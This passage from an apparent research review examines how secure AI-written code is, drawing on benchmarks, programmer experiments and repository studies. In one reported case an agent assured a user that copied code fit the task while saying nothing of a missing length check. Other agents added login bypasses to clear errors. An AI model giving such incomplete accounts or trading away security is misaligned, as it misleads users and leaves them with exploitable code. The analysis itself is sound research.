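if (path.len >= MAX_PATH - 2)      /* is there room for two more bytes? */
    return ERROR;
path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
```

The program reserves a fixed amount of memory for the path. Without the second and third lines, the program writes the two new bytes past the end of that memory if the parent path already fills it. Normal cards have shorter paths, so the unsafe version works until somebody presents a card, or data imitating one, with a path that is too long.

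OpenSC has separate code for another type of card, MyEID, that does almost the same job. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for similar code, found the MyEID function and copied its logic into the gap. In the version where the MyEID code had the length check, the new code had it too, and the attack failed. The researchers had removed the check from the MyEID code in the insecure version, so the new code also lacked it and the program crashed. The agent told the user in the insecure version that the MyEID code matched the behaviour the task required. It did match everything in the task description, but the description had not mentioned the length of the path.

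Copying from a similar function is normally good practice because it keeps a project consistent and saves work. Such copying also helps to explain why the effect was so much larger here than in the web services. An agent filling a gap in a C project has to study the surrounding code to find out how the project works, whereas in the web services the agent had a detailed specification and could treat the neighbouring code as optional examples.

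The size of the 35.4-point gap depends on how the researchers built the test. They chose places where similar code existed and where one missing check was enough to cause a crash. They also edited the surrounding code to make it more uniformly secure or insecure, whereas a real project may have a mixture. The test had no neutral condition, because nobody can fill in missing code in a function without the rest of the project, so the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the benefit from secure ones in unknown proportions.

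"Correct" is also a weaker standard in this experiment than in the first. The new code had to build, but the researchers did not test whether it did everything in the description. If some agents wrote safe code that didn't work, the secure-pass rates are too high.

The projects are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling it in 64% of its written reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to look up the original source in half of its attempts but had no internet access. Remembering the official fix could raise an agent's score, but it would help in both versions of the project, so it doesn't explain the difference in scores between them.

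### Instructions and self-review

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a sentence or two to the instructions. Telling the agents to follow the project's structure and style, as many programmers routinely do, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. In these tests, the instruction made agents more likely to reproduce unsafe patterns.

Two other instructions each narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. One told the agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs, and the other was a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice. The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68% when the surrounding code was insecure, and to 100% when it was secure. About a third of that agent's attempts still failed when the surrounding code was insecure.

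In the web services, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, rather than separating good examples from bad ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the warning did not reduce the harm from insecure neighbouring code compared with no instruction.

The researchers then asked three of the agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

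The agents could detect most of these flaws in review, even though they had left out the checks when writing the code. This is encouraging for AI review, but the 69.9% figure covers only vulnerable code. An agent that reported a missing check in every function would score 100%, and its reviews would be useless. Judging how well review works also requires knowing how often the agents report bugs in safe code.

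When the researchers instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar, equally vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence of what caused them, since it may be just a plausible story. But these explanations agree with the controlled comparison, which is much stronger evidence.

### From test tasks to real projects

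These failure rates can't be used directly as the share of flawed changes in the formula for surviving flaws, because the tests consist almost entirely of tasks where a security mistake is possible, and many real changes offer little opportunity for one. The tests provide an estimate of how often a model fails at such tasks, but not of what share of a project's changes resemble them. If that share is 5% and the model gets 40% of those changes wrong, then 2% of all changes are flawed (0.05 × 0.40), plus any flawed changes elsewhere. If the share is 20%, as it might be in a library that reads untrusted files, the figure is 8%.

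The experiment in C and C++ projects is the most relevant to infrastructure software, because it uses languages common in such software and tests libraries that other programs include. However, it covers only 20 tasks in five projects. Von Arx and colleagues tested only web services, and Veracode's four languages do not include C.

Almost all of this work lacks a comparison with human programmers. The original code cannot provide one in the C and C++ tasks of Sun and colleagues or in the test by Asare and colleagues, because it was vulnerable in every case. Programmers new to the code might well copy from the nearest similar function too. In some of the 20 cases, the unsafe version of the pattern was already the more common one before the researchers changed anything, so the projects' own contributors had repeated it.

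The tests also stop when the model or agent hands over its code. In a real project, somebody may still reject the code, which would reduce the number of flaws that survive. Experiments with programmers show how often this happens. But copied flaws may be harder to notice than others, because a reviewer checking whether the new code fits the rest of the project will see that it does. In the OpenSC example, the unsafe function would have looked just like its neighbour.

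Sun and colleagues worry that unsafe patterns will multiply over many rounds, as an agent copies one, the project accepts the copy, and the next agent finds two examples instead of one. They found that a larger number of insecure neighbours does more harm, which fits this prediction, but they tested only a single round. The process could also run the other way, because secure examples spread too. A maintainer who fixes every copy of a flaw, not only the one in the bug report, also improves the code that agents will write next.

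## Experiments with programmers who use an assistant

Tests of a model alone leave out programmers, who can reject or repair unsafe suggestions but can also add flaws of their own. Four experiments comparing code that programmers wrote with and without an assistant reached conclusions ranging from clear harm to a possible small benefit.

### Experiments with early assistants

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

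The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. When asked to encrypt a message, 17 of the 33 people with the assistant wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 without it. Another task was to open a file only if it was inside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant often wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". But `/safedir/../private.txt` also begins that way, and the two dots mean "go up one folder", so this path leads outside the folder. A safe program works out where the path leads before checking it. Four people in each group wrote a secure solution (12% of those with the assistant and 29% of those without), though not all of these solutions worked. Some of those who succeeded had found the solution on the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less.

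A third task was to write code that adds a name and an age to a database. The assistant often wrote code that pasted the user's text into the query, as in the unsafe version of the item search, and 12 of the 33 people who had the assistant submitted code open to SQL injection. Among the 14 people without the assistant, the rate was 7% (one person) according to the paper's text, but 21% (three people) according to its table. The difference between the groups is statistically significant only if the lower figure is correct.

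The overall evidence of harm is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and accounted for participants' experience, the assistant's effect had a p-value of 0.056, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5.6% of the time.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) used a longer task and found little sign of harm. 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Each item in the list held the memory address of the next, so mistakes with addresses could make the program read or overwrite the wrong memory. Half the students received suggestions from a less powerful version of Codex as they typed.

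The researchers read all the code and counted severe bugs per line. They then tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in the assisted group, a limit borrowed from medical trials. They could rule it out across all the functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite across those that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), the functions most likely to reach users.

Students in the assisted group wrote 63% of their bugs themselves, and about 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. They also wrote 60% of the lines, so their own code was about as buggy as the model's. But the students' code and the model's suggestions influenced each other. One common bug stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program could later read memory that no longer held the name. Of the 24 assisted students who had this bug in their final code, 17 first encountered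 it in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it themselves, and the model then suggested it to five of them.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, write two C functions, one with Copilot and one without. One function signed a user in, and the other, which turned out to be harder, carried out a list of transactions. The researchers scored each working solution by the share of relevant weakness classes it avoided. The median score for the sign-in function was 82 out of 100 with or without Copilot. For the harder function, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

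This experiment found no statistically significant difference in security on complex tasks (p = 0.36), although people often cite it as evidence that Copilot improves security on them. The comparison used only 18 working solutions, and the average scores differed by 7 points, less than one weakness class out of 12. Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing a hard problem stop thinking about security and focus on getting something working, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as they are on easier problems. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they have too little data to support it.

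### Two security tasks for professionals

Mousavi and colleagues used a newer model and recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. In one task, the developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. To do this safely, a program must use a current version of the encryption protocol, check that the server's certificate is genuine, and check that the certificate belongs to the intended server. If it skips the last check, an attacker can present a valid certificate for a different server and intercept the traffic.

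The other task used OAuth, a system that lets people give a program access to an account without revealing their password. The developers had to write code that obtains a user's permission to access a Gmail account so that the program can count unread messages. A secure version has to, for example, protect the secret that identifies the program to Google and confirm that the reply it receives belongs to the request it sent.

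If everyone had used Copilot for the same task, the researchers could not have separated Copilot's effect from the difficulty of the task. If everyone had used it first, practice or tiredness could have distorted the results. They therefore randomly divided the developers into four groups of 11:

| First task | Second task |
|---|---|
| Connection, with Copilot | Authorisation, without Copilot |
| Connection, without Copilot | Authorisation, with Copilot |
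| Authorisation, with Copilot | Connection, without Copilot |
| Authorisation, without Copilot | Connection, with Copilot |

For each task, this gave 22 people with Copilot and 22 without.

All 44 connection programs worked, and Copilot cut the average time from 26 minutes to 14. On the harder authorisation task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average times were 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it. The increase in working code was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the developers' backgrounds (p = 0.007).

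None of the programs was fully secure. In the connection task, 19 developers without Copilot and 18 with it used an outdated version of the protocol or didn't specify one. Two without Copilot and one with it told the program to accept any certificate. None of the 44 checked that the certificate belonged to the right server. Programs for this task averaged 1.95 flaws without Copilot and 1.86 with it. In the authorisation task, five of the six types of flaw occurred both with and without Copilot. The sixth, sending data without encryption, occurred in two programs, both written without Copilot.

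This is weak evidence that Copilot has no effect on security. Several of the flaws occurred in every program, so Copilot could not have made them more common. The software library's defaults seem to have mattered much more than Copilot. Java checks by default that a certificate is genuine, and 41 of 44 developers left that check in place. The developers had to add the check of the server's name themselves, and none did.

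Copilot doubled the number of working authorisation programs, from 10 to 20. All the working programs were insecure, with or without Copilot, so the flawed share in the formula for surviving flaws stayed at 100%. At work, the developers without Copilot would probably have had more time, and many would eventually have finished. Some of the extra insecure code might therefore have been written later without Copilot, rather than not at all.

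Seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, but five had copied a sentence from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review finished authorisation code, received advice about storing credentials, and left the code unchanged. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's code still accepted any certificate, though it came with a warning to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to check again, it fixed the problem.

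The researchers then reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version but only 42% of the missing server-name checks. For the authorisation task, it gave advice about storing secrets but did not mention three other flaws that every program had. Asking for a review takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but here Copilot often missed the same flaws that the developers had missed.

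### Confidence in insecure code

Programmers who know that their code may be insecure can ask someone to check it, so false confidence could matter as much as the flaws. On every task in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, those with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Trust may have made people less careful, or people who knew more about security may have trusted the assistant less and written better code.

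Mousavi and colleagues also found widespread overconfidence, but it was about as common without Copilot. After each task, the developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They agreed in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and the same number without it, and they were wrong every time. They explicitly disagreed in 3 cases with Copilot and 8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is therefore well established that programmers overestimate the security of their code, but much less clear that assistants make this worse.

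### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Assistant | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Worse on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | Codex, less powerful version | At most about 10% more severe bugs per line |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, early version | No significant difference |
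| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | No significant difference |

The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues set short problems that people could solve by pasting in a complete answer from the assistant, including its flaw. The shopping list and the two functions that Asare and colleagues set were longer tasks, for which people combined suggestions with their own code. But the tasks cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the developers in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues could also ask Copilot for a complete answer, and using it did not make their code significantly less secure. The programming language may also matter. The one task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm was in C, the only language that Sandoval and Asare and their colleagues tested. Nobody directly copied the assistant's output for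 that task, partly because Codex kept answering in other languages.

It is hard to tell how much the participants' experience mattered. The only experiment in which all the participants were professionals also used the newest model and different tasks, so any of these could explain its results.

The way researchers count flaws can reverse a result. In the experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, students with an assistant had 22% fewer severe bugs per line, on average, than students without one, among functions that passed the basic tests. But they had about 5% more per function and, because they also completed more functions, 54% more in total (278 compared with 180). Bugs per line is a reasonable measure of code quality, but it favors groups that write longer programs. The total is closer to what users face if programmers use an assistant to produce more software.

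The results also depend on how strictly the code was scored. Mousavi and colleagues counted a program as flawed if it didn't specify a protocol version, though this is harmful only if the default version is insecure. All four teams relied mainly on people reading the code, because automatic tools had proved unreliable or because the judgments required expertise. When Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL, the static analysis tool used in the early tests of Copilot, it found none of the vulnerabilities in their sample programs.

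All four experiments were also small. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that developers are hard to recruit and that results vary considerably between study designs. The experiments may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The strongest evidence of harm falls just short of statistical significance when all the tasks are combined, and the experiments that found no significant difference could easily have missed a small one. Most of these results are consistent with either a small increase in the flawed share or no increase.

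### Changing the code later

Flaws that get through will take longer to repair if AI-assisted code is harder to understand. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The researchers then randomly gave each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

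The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether the program they received had been written with or without AI assistance. This is some evidence that AI-assisted code was not much harder to work with. But only 75 people took part in this stage, and the researchers had wanted 128. With 75, they had about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect and a 57% chance of detecting a medium one. Many participants also took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on the participants' own estimates of how long they had worked.

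The experiment provides less evidence about repairing security flaws. The developers were adding a feature, not searching for a mistake, and the main quality score measured how complicated the code was. A missing length check, like the one behind Heartbleed, makes code shorter and simpler, so it would not lower such a score. The score is also a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. The new developers had never seen the programs, so the experiment could not show whether people who use AI understand their own code less well when they return to it. Borg and colleagues mention this risk as a topic for future research.

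### Coding agents

These experiments all tested assistants that are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents became common. No published trial appears to compare the security of code from programmers with and without a current agent. Newer models may write safer code, but programmers may read less of it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), which tested 400 agent-built web applications, notes that often no human reads the lines that an application's security depends on.

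The closest study of security is *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them complete security-relevant tasks with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent running a 2025 model. None of the developers mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. They mostly thought about security when reviewing the code, and they trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. Some had developed useful habits, such as restricting what an agent could do or asking it afterwards whether any security concerns remained.

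Bappy and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI, so their study cannot show whether the agent made the code less secure. It does suggest that Copilot users are not the only developers who leave security out of their prompts. The developers in this study were most likely to think about security when reviewing finished code, which makes that review more important.

Programmers may be more selective in projects they know well. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, and accepted fewer than 44% of the code it generated. Participants in the experiment by Asare and colleagues accepted about 84% of Copilot's suggestions. The tools and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to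 assume that experienced maintainers accept code as readily as students do in a one-hour exercise. Becker and colleagues measured time rather than security. Their developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, so programmers can misjudge an assistant's effect on their work even when that effect is easy to measure.

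## Studies of AI-written code in public repositories

Public repositories contain code that somebody decided to keep and that other people may already be using. Experiments with programmers cannot show what projects keep, because they end when the participants hand in their code. However, it is hard to tell which parts of a repository a model wrote. Researchers have relied on programmers' comments, a statistical detector, the names under which agents submit changes, and AI signatures. Each method finds a different sort of code, so their results can differ even if the models' code is equally secure.

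### Code that programmers credited to AI

For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot". Many of the results only mentioned the tool or solved practice exercises, so two of the researchers checked all 3,589 by hand. They kept 335 single files with a comment crediting AI, and 116 projects whose description said AI had written everything. The final set was 733 Python and JavaScript files, nearly all from Copilot.

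The researchers ran two static analysis tools on each file and checked the warnings by hand, discarding false alarms and flaws in code that AI had not written. They found at least one weakness in 27.3% of the files (29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript). The 628 weaknesses belonged to 43 classes. The most common, with 114 cases, was the use of predictable random numbers (CWE-330). A predictable number is dangerous if it protects an account, for instance as a password-reset code, but usually harmless if it sets where a monster appears in a game. About 16% of the Python files came from games.

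Fu and colleagues also asked Copilot's chat feature to repair 295 of the weaknesses. It removed 19.3% of them in response to a simple "fix" command and 55.5% when the request included the scanners' warnings. They counted a repair as successful if the scanners no longer raised the warning, but that doesn't show that the code still worked.

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe searched for similar phrases in February 2024 and relied more on automatic filters. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, about 95% of them credited to ChatGPT, and dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL found at least one weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files (12.1%). The rate was 16–19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 2.5–7% for TypeScript, depending on the AI tool.

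The two overall rates, 27.3% and 12.1%, come from studies with different methods and languages, so they don't establish that ChatGPT writes safer code than Copilot or that AI code became safer between the studies. Part of the gap comes from TypeScript, which had the lowest rates and which only Schreiber and Tippe included. They also used one scanner where Fu and colleagues used two, and a second scanner can only add findings. But Fu and colleagues removed false alarms by hand, which lowered their rate. Nobody has run both methods on the same files, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the methods were the same.

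The studies also differ in what they count as a weakness. Schreiber and Tippe included every CodeQL finding that matched an entry in MITRE's catalogue, which includes some faults that only make code untidy. Of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python code, 136 were variables that the program set but never used. The share of files with an exploitable flaw may therefore be well below 12.1%, unless CodeQL missed many such flaws.

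Comments also give little indication of where the AI-written part of a file ends. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, and the first flaw was typically 43 lines further down. A person may have written some of those lines.

The paper's comparison of tools is even less reliable. The paper suggests Copilot for Python when security matters, because Copilot produced 1,739 lines of code per weakness and ChatGPT only 399. But the paper's totals give 163 lines per weakness for Copilot (38,697 ÷ 238) and 229 for ChatGPT (565,991 ÷ 2,468), which favors ChatGPT. The ranking also reverses for JavaScript and TypeScript. The published figures may be averages over individual files, but a ranking that depends on the averaging method is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

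Both samples consist of code from developers who chose to mention AI, and who could be unusually careful or could be beginners. Most of their projects were small and little known, and about 61% of those that Schreiber and Tippe collected had no stars. Neither team scanned similar files written by people. CodeQL would find weaknesses in many of those too, so the studies show that flawed AI code ends up in public projects but not whether it is worse than human-written code.

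### A detector applied to major projects

A detector of AI-written code can cover projects whose developers never mention AI. Wang and colleagues, from Peking University and Tencent, applied one to the files changed between January 2022 and mid-2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

Their detector combines five existing programs for recognising AI-written prose. Each program scores a file from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that AI wrote it. The program with the fewest false alarms goes first, and if its score is above 0.9, the detector labels the file as AI-written. Otherwise it takes a weighted average in which the first program counts twice:

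score = (2 × first + second + third + fourth + fifth) ÷ 6

A file that scores at least 0.53 counts as AI-written, and anything lower counts as human.

The researchers chose the programs and tested the result using about 40,000 human-written files from 2008–2010, when no AI could have written them, and the same number of files that 11 language models wrote for 165 set tasks. The detector recognised 72% of the AI files. Its other reported scores imply that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written.

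That second error rate is a serious problem for the main results. The table shows the share of files that the detector labelled as AI-written, and the share that remains after applying the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used for their own detector:

| Type of file | Labelled as AI-written | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45% | 39% |
| C# | 45% | 38% |
| C | 27% | below zero |
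| Java | 25% | below zero |
| Documentation | 39% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34% | 13% |
| Tests | 22% | below zero |
| Configuration and data | 10% | below zero |

A share below zero is impossible, so the error rates from the test can't apply to all of these files. For example, the detector can't have wrongly flagged 29% of human-written configuration files if it flagged only 10% of all configuration files. Since its error rates must vary a lot between kinds of code, the differences in the table could come from the detector rather than from how people use AI.

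The test files suggest that the detector may partly be separating new code from old, or web code from other code. The paper names ten languages for its human test code, and the list omits C and also TypeScript, which first appeared in 2012. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI files but only 26% of the human ones. The detector's performance on infrastructure software is especially uncertain, because only 166 of the roughly 40,000 AI files were in the category "platforms and systems".

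The trend over time is also hard to believe. For languages such as C, C++, Rust and Java, the AI share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and fell to about 19% in the first quarter of 2023, just after the release. Copilot was already available in 2022, but developers had no obvious reason to use AI less once ChatGPT came out. The same paper also reports an AI contribution of 60–68% throughout 2022, while Daniotti and colleagues estimated 5% that year for Python functions from developers in the United States. The early peak is most likely due to false positives.

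The paper's abstract also conflicts with its detailed results. According to the abstract, AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation and routine code, and core logic is mostly human-written. The results section instead emphasizes how much core logic is AI-written. Both descriptions of core logic are consistent with an AI share of 34%, but the abstract is contradicted by the detector's finding of less AI-written code in tests than in core logic.

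### How detection errors distort comparisons

False positives distort results most where AI-written code is rare. If AI wrote 10% of the files in a C project and the detector had the same error rates as in the test, it would flag about 33% of the files, but only about 22% of the flagged files would be AI-written. A comparison of flagged and unflagged files would then mostly compare human-written files with other human-written files.

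This can hide a real difference. If 10% of the AI files in that project had a flaw and 5% of the human ones did, the researchers would find flaws in about 6.1% of the files labelled AI and 5.2% of those labelled human. AI code would be twice as likely to be flawed, but they would find almost no gap. The errors can also create a false difference. If the detector is more likely to flag web code as AI-written, for instance, "AI code" will seem to have more of the flaws typical of web code, whoever wrote it.

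Wang and colleagues attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities they examined to people and the rest to AI. But a detector that flags 29% of human code as AI-written would attribute that much to AI even if people had written all of it. The finding is therefore not evidence that AI introduced any of the vulnerabilities.

AI supposedly wrote 25–45% of the files but less than 25% of the vulnerabilities. Comparing these shares would unfairly favour AI, because some vulnerabilities that became public in recent years are probably in code older than the AI tools.

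The researchers also calculated whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes:

net score = share of vulnerable code attributed to AI − share of fixes attributed to AI

If the detector attributed 40 of 200 vulnerable pieces of code to AI (20%) and 35 of the 200 fixes (17.5%), the score would be +2.5 points, which is what the paper reports for C. Its other scores include +0.4 for Rust, +2.7 for C++, +4.9 for PHP and +7.6 for C#. The scores are positive in every language. They are lowest in languages common in infrastructure software, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to more careful developers.

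A low score would be only mildly reassuring even if the labels were right, because the score would also be close to zero if AI introduced many vulnerabilities in Rust and fixed almost as many. The labels are also especially fragile here, because a vulnerable piece of code and its fix often differ by only a few lines. The score depends on the cases where the detector labelled the two versions differently, and a small edit could push a borderline case over the threshold. Later in the paper, the result is reversed, with AI's share of fixes 3–5 points above its share of introductions in 2022 and still higher for most of the following years. The paper does not explain the contradiction, so it is unclear whether the net effect was positive or negative.

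The vulnerabilities attributed to AI were about as severe as those attributed to people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 on a 10-point scale. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-attributed vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the others. This gap could mean that AI-written code is more exposed to attack, but a detector that labels web code as AI-written too often would produce the same gap.

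### Five coding agents compared with people

Coding agents often submit changes under their own name, so researchers can identify much of their work without a detector. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. They date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from projects with more than 100 stars. For merged changes, the study also checked whether anyone reverted (undid) them within 90 days:

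| Author | Pull requests merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the early model of the same name. Its code was reverted significantly less often than people's, and Devin's was reverted significantly more often. The differences for the other three agents could be due to chance. Kraishan points out that an average for "AI code" would have hidden the contrast between Codex and Devin.

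The study also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns linked to eight classes of weakness, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of those from people. Much of the gap came from passwords and similar secrets, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code had the highest rate, at 9.5%, but its pull requests changed a median of 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

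This is the best comparison with people among the repository studies, but many of the agents' pull requests come from projects for which the study has no human pull requests. All the human pull requests come from 810 projects, which account for only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The comparison of reverts includes 17,756 merged changes by Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of these were in other projects. Codex may have had fewer reverts because people gave it easier tasks or used it in less active projects.

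The way Kraishan identified reverts could add to this problem. The study took the file that each pull request changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for signs of a revert. A commit that undid someone else's change to the file could therefore count as a revert of the pull request. Files that many people work on would tend to have higher revert rates regardless of who wrote the original change. The study would have missed cases where a maintainer rewrote bad code without calling it a revert.

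Even a perfect count of reverts would be weak evidence about security, because projects usually revert changes that cause visible trouble. The code behind Heartbleed worked well enough to stay for two years. Pattern searches are also limited, because they can find a dangerous line but not a missing length or permission check. The study is reasonable evidence that projects didn't generally discard merged agent code faster than human code in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the agents' code was as secure.

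The low merge rates for some agents are somewhat encouraging because they suggest that projects don't accept whatever an agent submits. People merged fewer than half of Copilot's pull requests, for example. But the study doesn't report why the others weren't merged, so security may have had little to do with it.

### Applications written almost entirely by AI

In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and lets an agent write nearly all of it. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 such applications from GitHub, made with Claude Code or Lovable, an app-building service. They included an application only if it began with an AI commit and AI signatures covered at least 90% of its commits and 90% of its lines. The typical application had about 8,250 lines of code and took eight days to build.

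About 96% were web applications, of which 984 were running on the public internet. The researchers audited a random 200 of these in several steps:

1. Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and checked which commits had introduced the flaws, which left 2,125 candidates from AI-written code.
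3. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the running application, which left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that they both considered exploitable.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The most common problem was broken access control, which lets users see or do things that should be off limits and affected 64% of the applications. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, affected 54%.

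One application had a sign-in function that, in simplified form, worked like this:

```javascript
app.post('/signin', async (request) => {
  const user = await findUserByEmail(request.email)
  // TODO: check the password once the database stores it
  logIn(user)
})
```

In one application, anyone who knew a user's email address could sign in as that user. The agent had left a note to add the password check later, but neither the agent nor the person using it added it. In another application, an agent wrote a check for a secret access key and applied it to new functions but not to 11 older ones, which stayed open to anyone.

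Deng and colleagues attribute 13.5% of the vulnerabilities to cases like these, where a security measure was forgotten or only partly implemented. Another 23% came from putting function ahead of security, for instance by adding a login bypass to remove an error message. In the remaining 63%, neither the user nor the agent seemed to recognise what security required. The researchers inferred these causes from code, comments and commit histories, so the causes are less certain than the vulnerabilities themselves.

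The audit is strong evidence that the applications were insecure, because at least two people had to agree on every vulnerability. But it did not compare them with applications written by people, and a beginner who built a web application alone in eight days might do just as badly. The paper lists figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security, in which broken access control affects only 3.7% of applications, but it warns against a direct comparison because the data and methods differ. Four AI audits of each application could easily find flaws that an ordinary scan would miss.

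The 91% also depends on the size of the applications. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code had 2.1 vulnerabilities on average, and those with more than 20,000 had 12.4, although the larger ones had fewer per line. A large application is more likely to have at least one vulnerability even if its code is better.

The audit's high rate is compatible with the 2.9% in the study of pull requests. A pull request is usually a small change to an existing project, while the audit covered whole applications. The most common flaw in the audit usually involved a missing check, which a search for dangerous lines can't find. The projects probably also differed in how much of the code people reviewed. When an agent writes at least 90% of an application within days, it may be that nobody reads the code. Almost every flaw the agent introduces would then survive, so the share missed by checks in the formula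 for surviving flaws would be close to 100%. That share should be lower in an established project that reviews its changes, so the audit's result is a poor guide to infrastructure software.

### The missing C code

Only two of these five studies compare AI code with human code at all, and one of them uses labels that are often wrong:

| Study | Sign that AI wrote the code | Software | Human comparison |
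|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Comments and project descriptions | Python and JavaScript, mostly small projects | None |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Comments | Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Detector | The 1,000 most-starred projects, including C, C++ and Rust | Code that the detector labelled human |
| Kraishan | Name on the pull request | Projects with over 100 stars; security patterns in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript only | Human pull requests, partly from the same projects |
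| Deng and colleagues | AI signatures | Web applications | None |

C and C++ are missing partly because of how static analysis works. CodeQL can examine a single Python file on its own, but it normally has to monitor the compilation of a C program, and a file taken out of its project often can't be compiled. Fu and colleagues left out compiled languages for this reason. Schreiber and Tippe collected 852 C and C++ files but excluded them. C and C++ were the largest group among the files credited to Copilot, at 40%, so the study's results for Copilot omit a large share of the Copilot files it found.

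Researchers could avoid this problem by analysing whole projects that they can compile and comparing signed agent commits with human commits to the same parts of the code. They could also start from published advisories and search the history of the flawed code for AI signatures. This works in any language but finds only flaws that are already known.

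## Vulnerabilities and incidents traced to AI-written code

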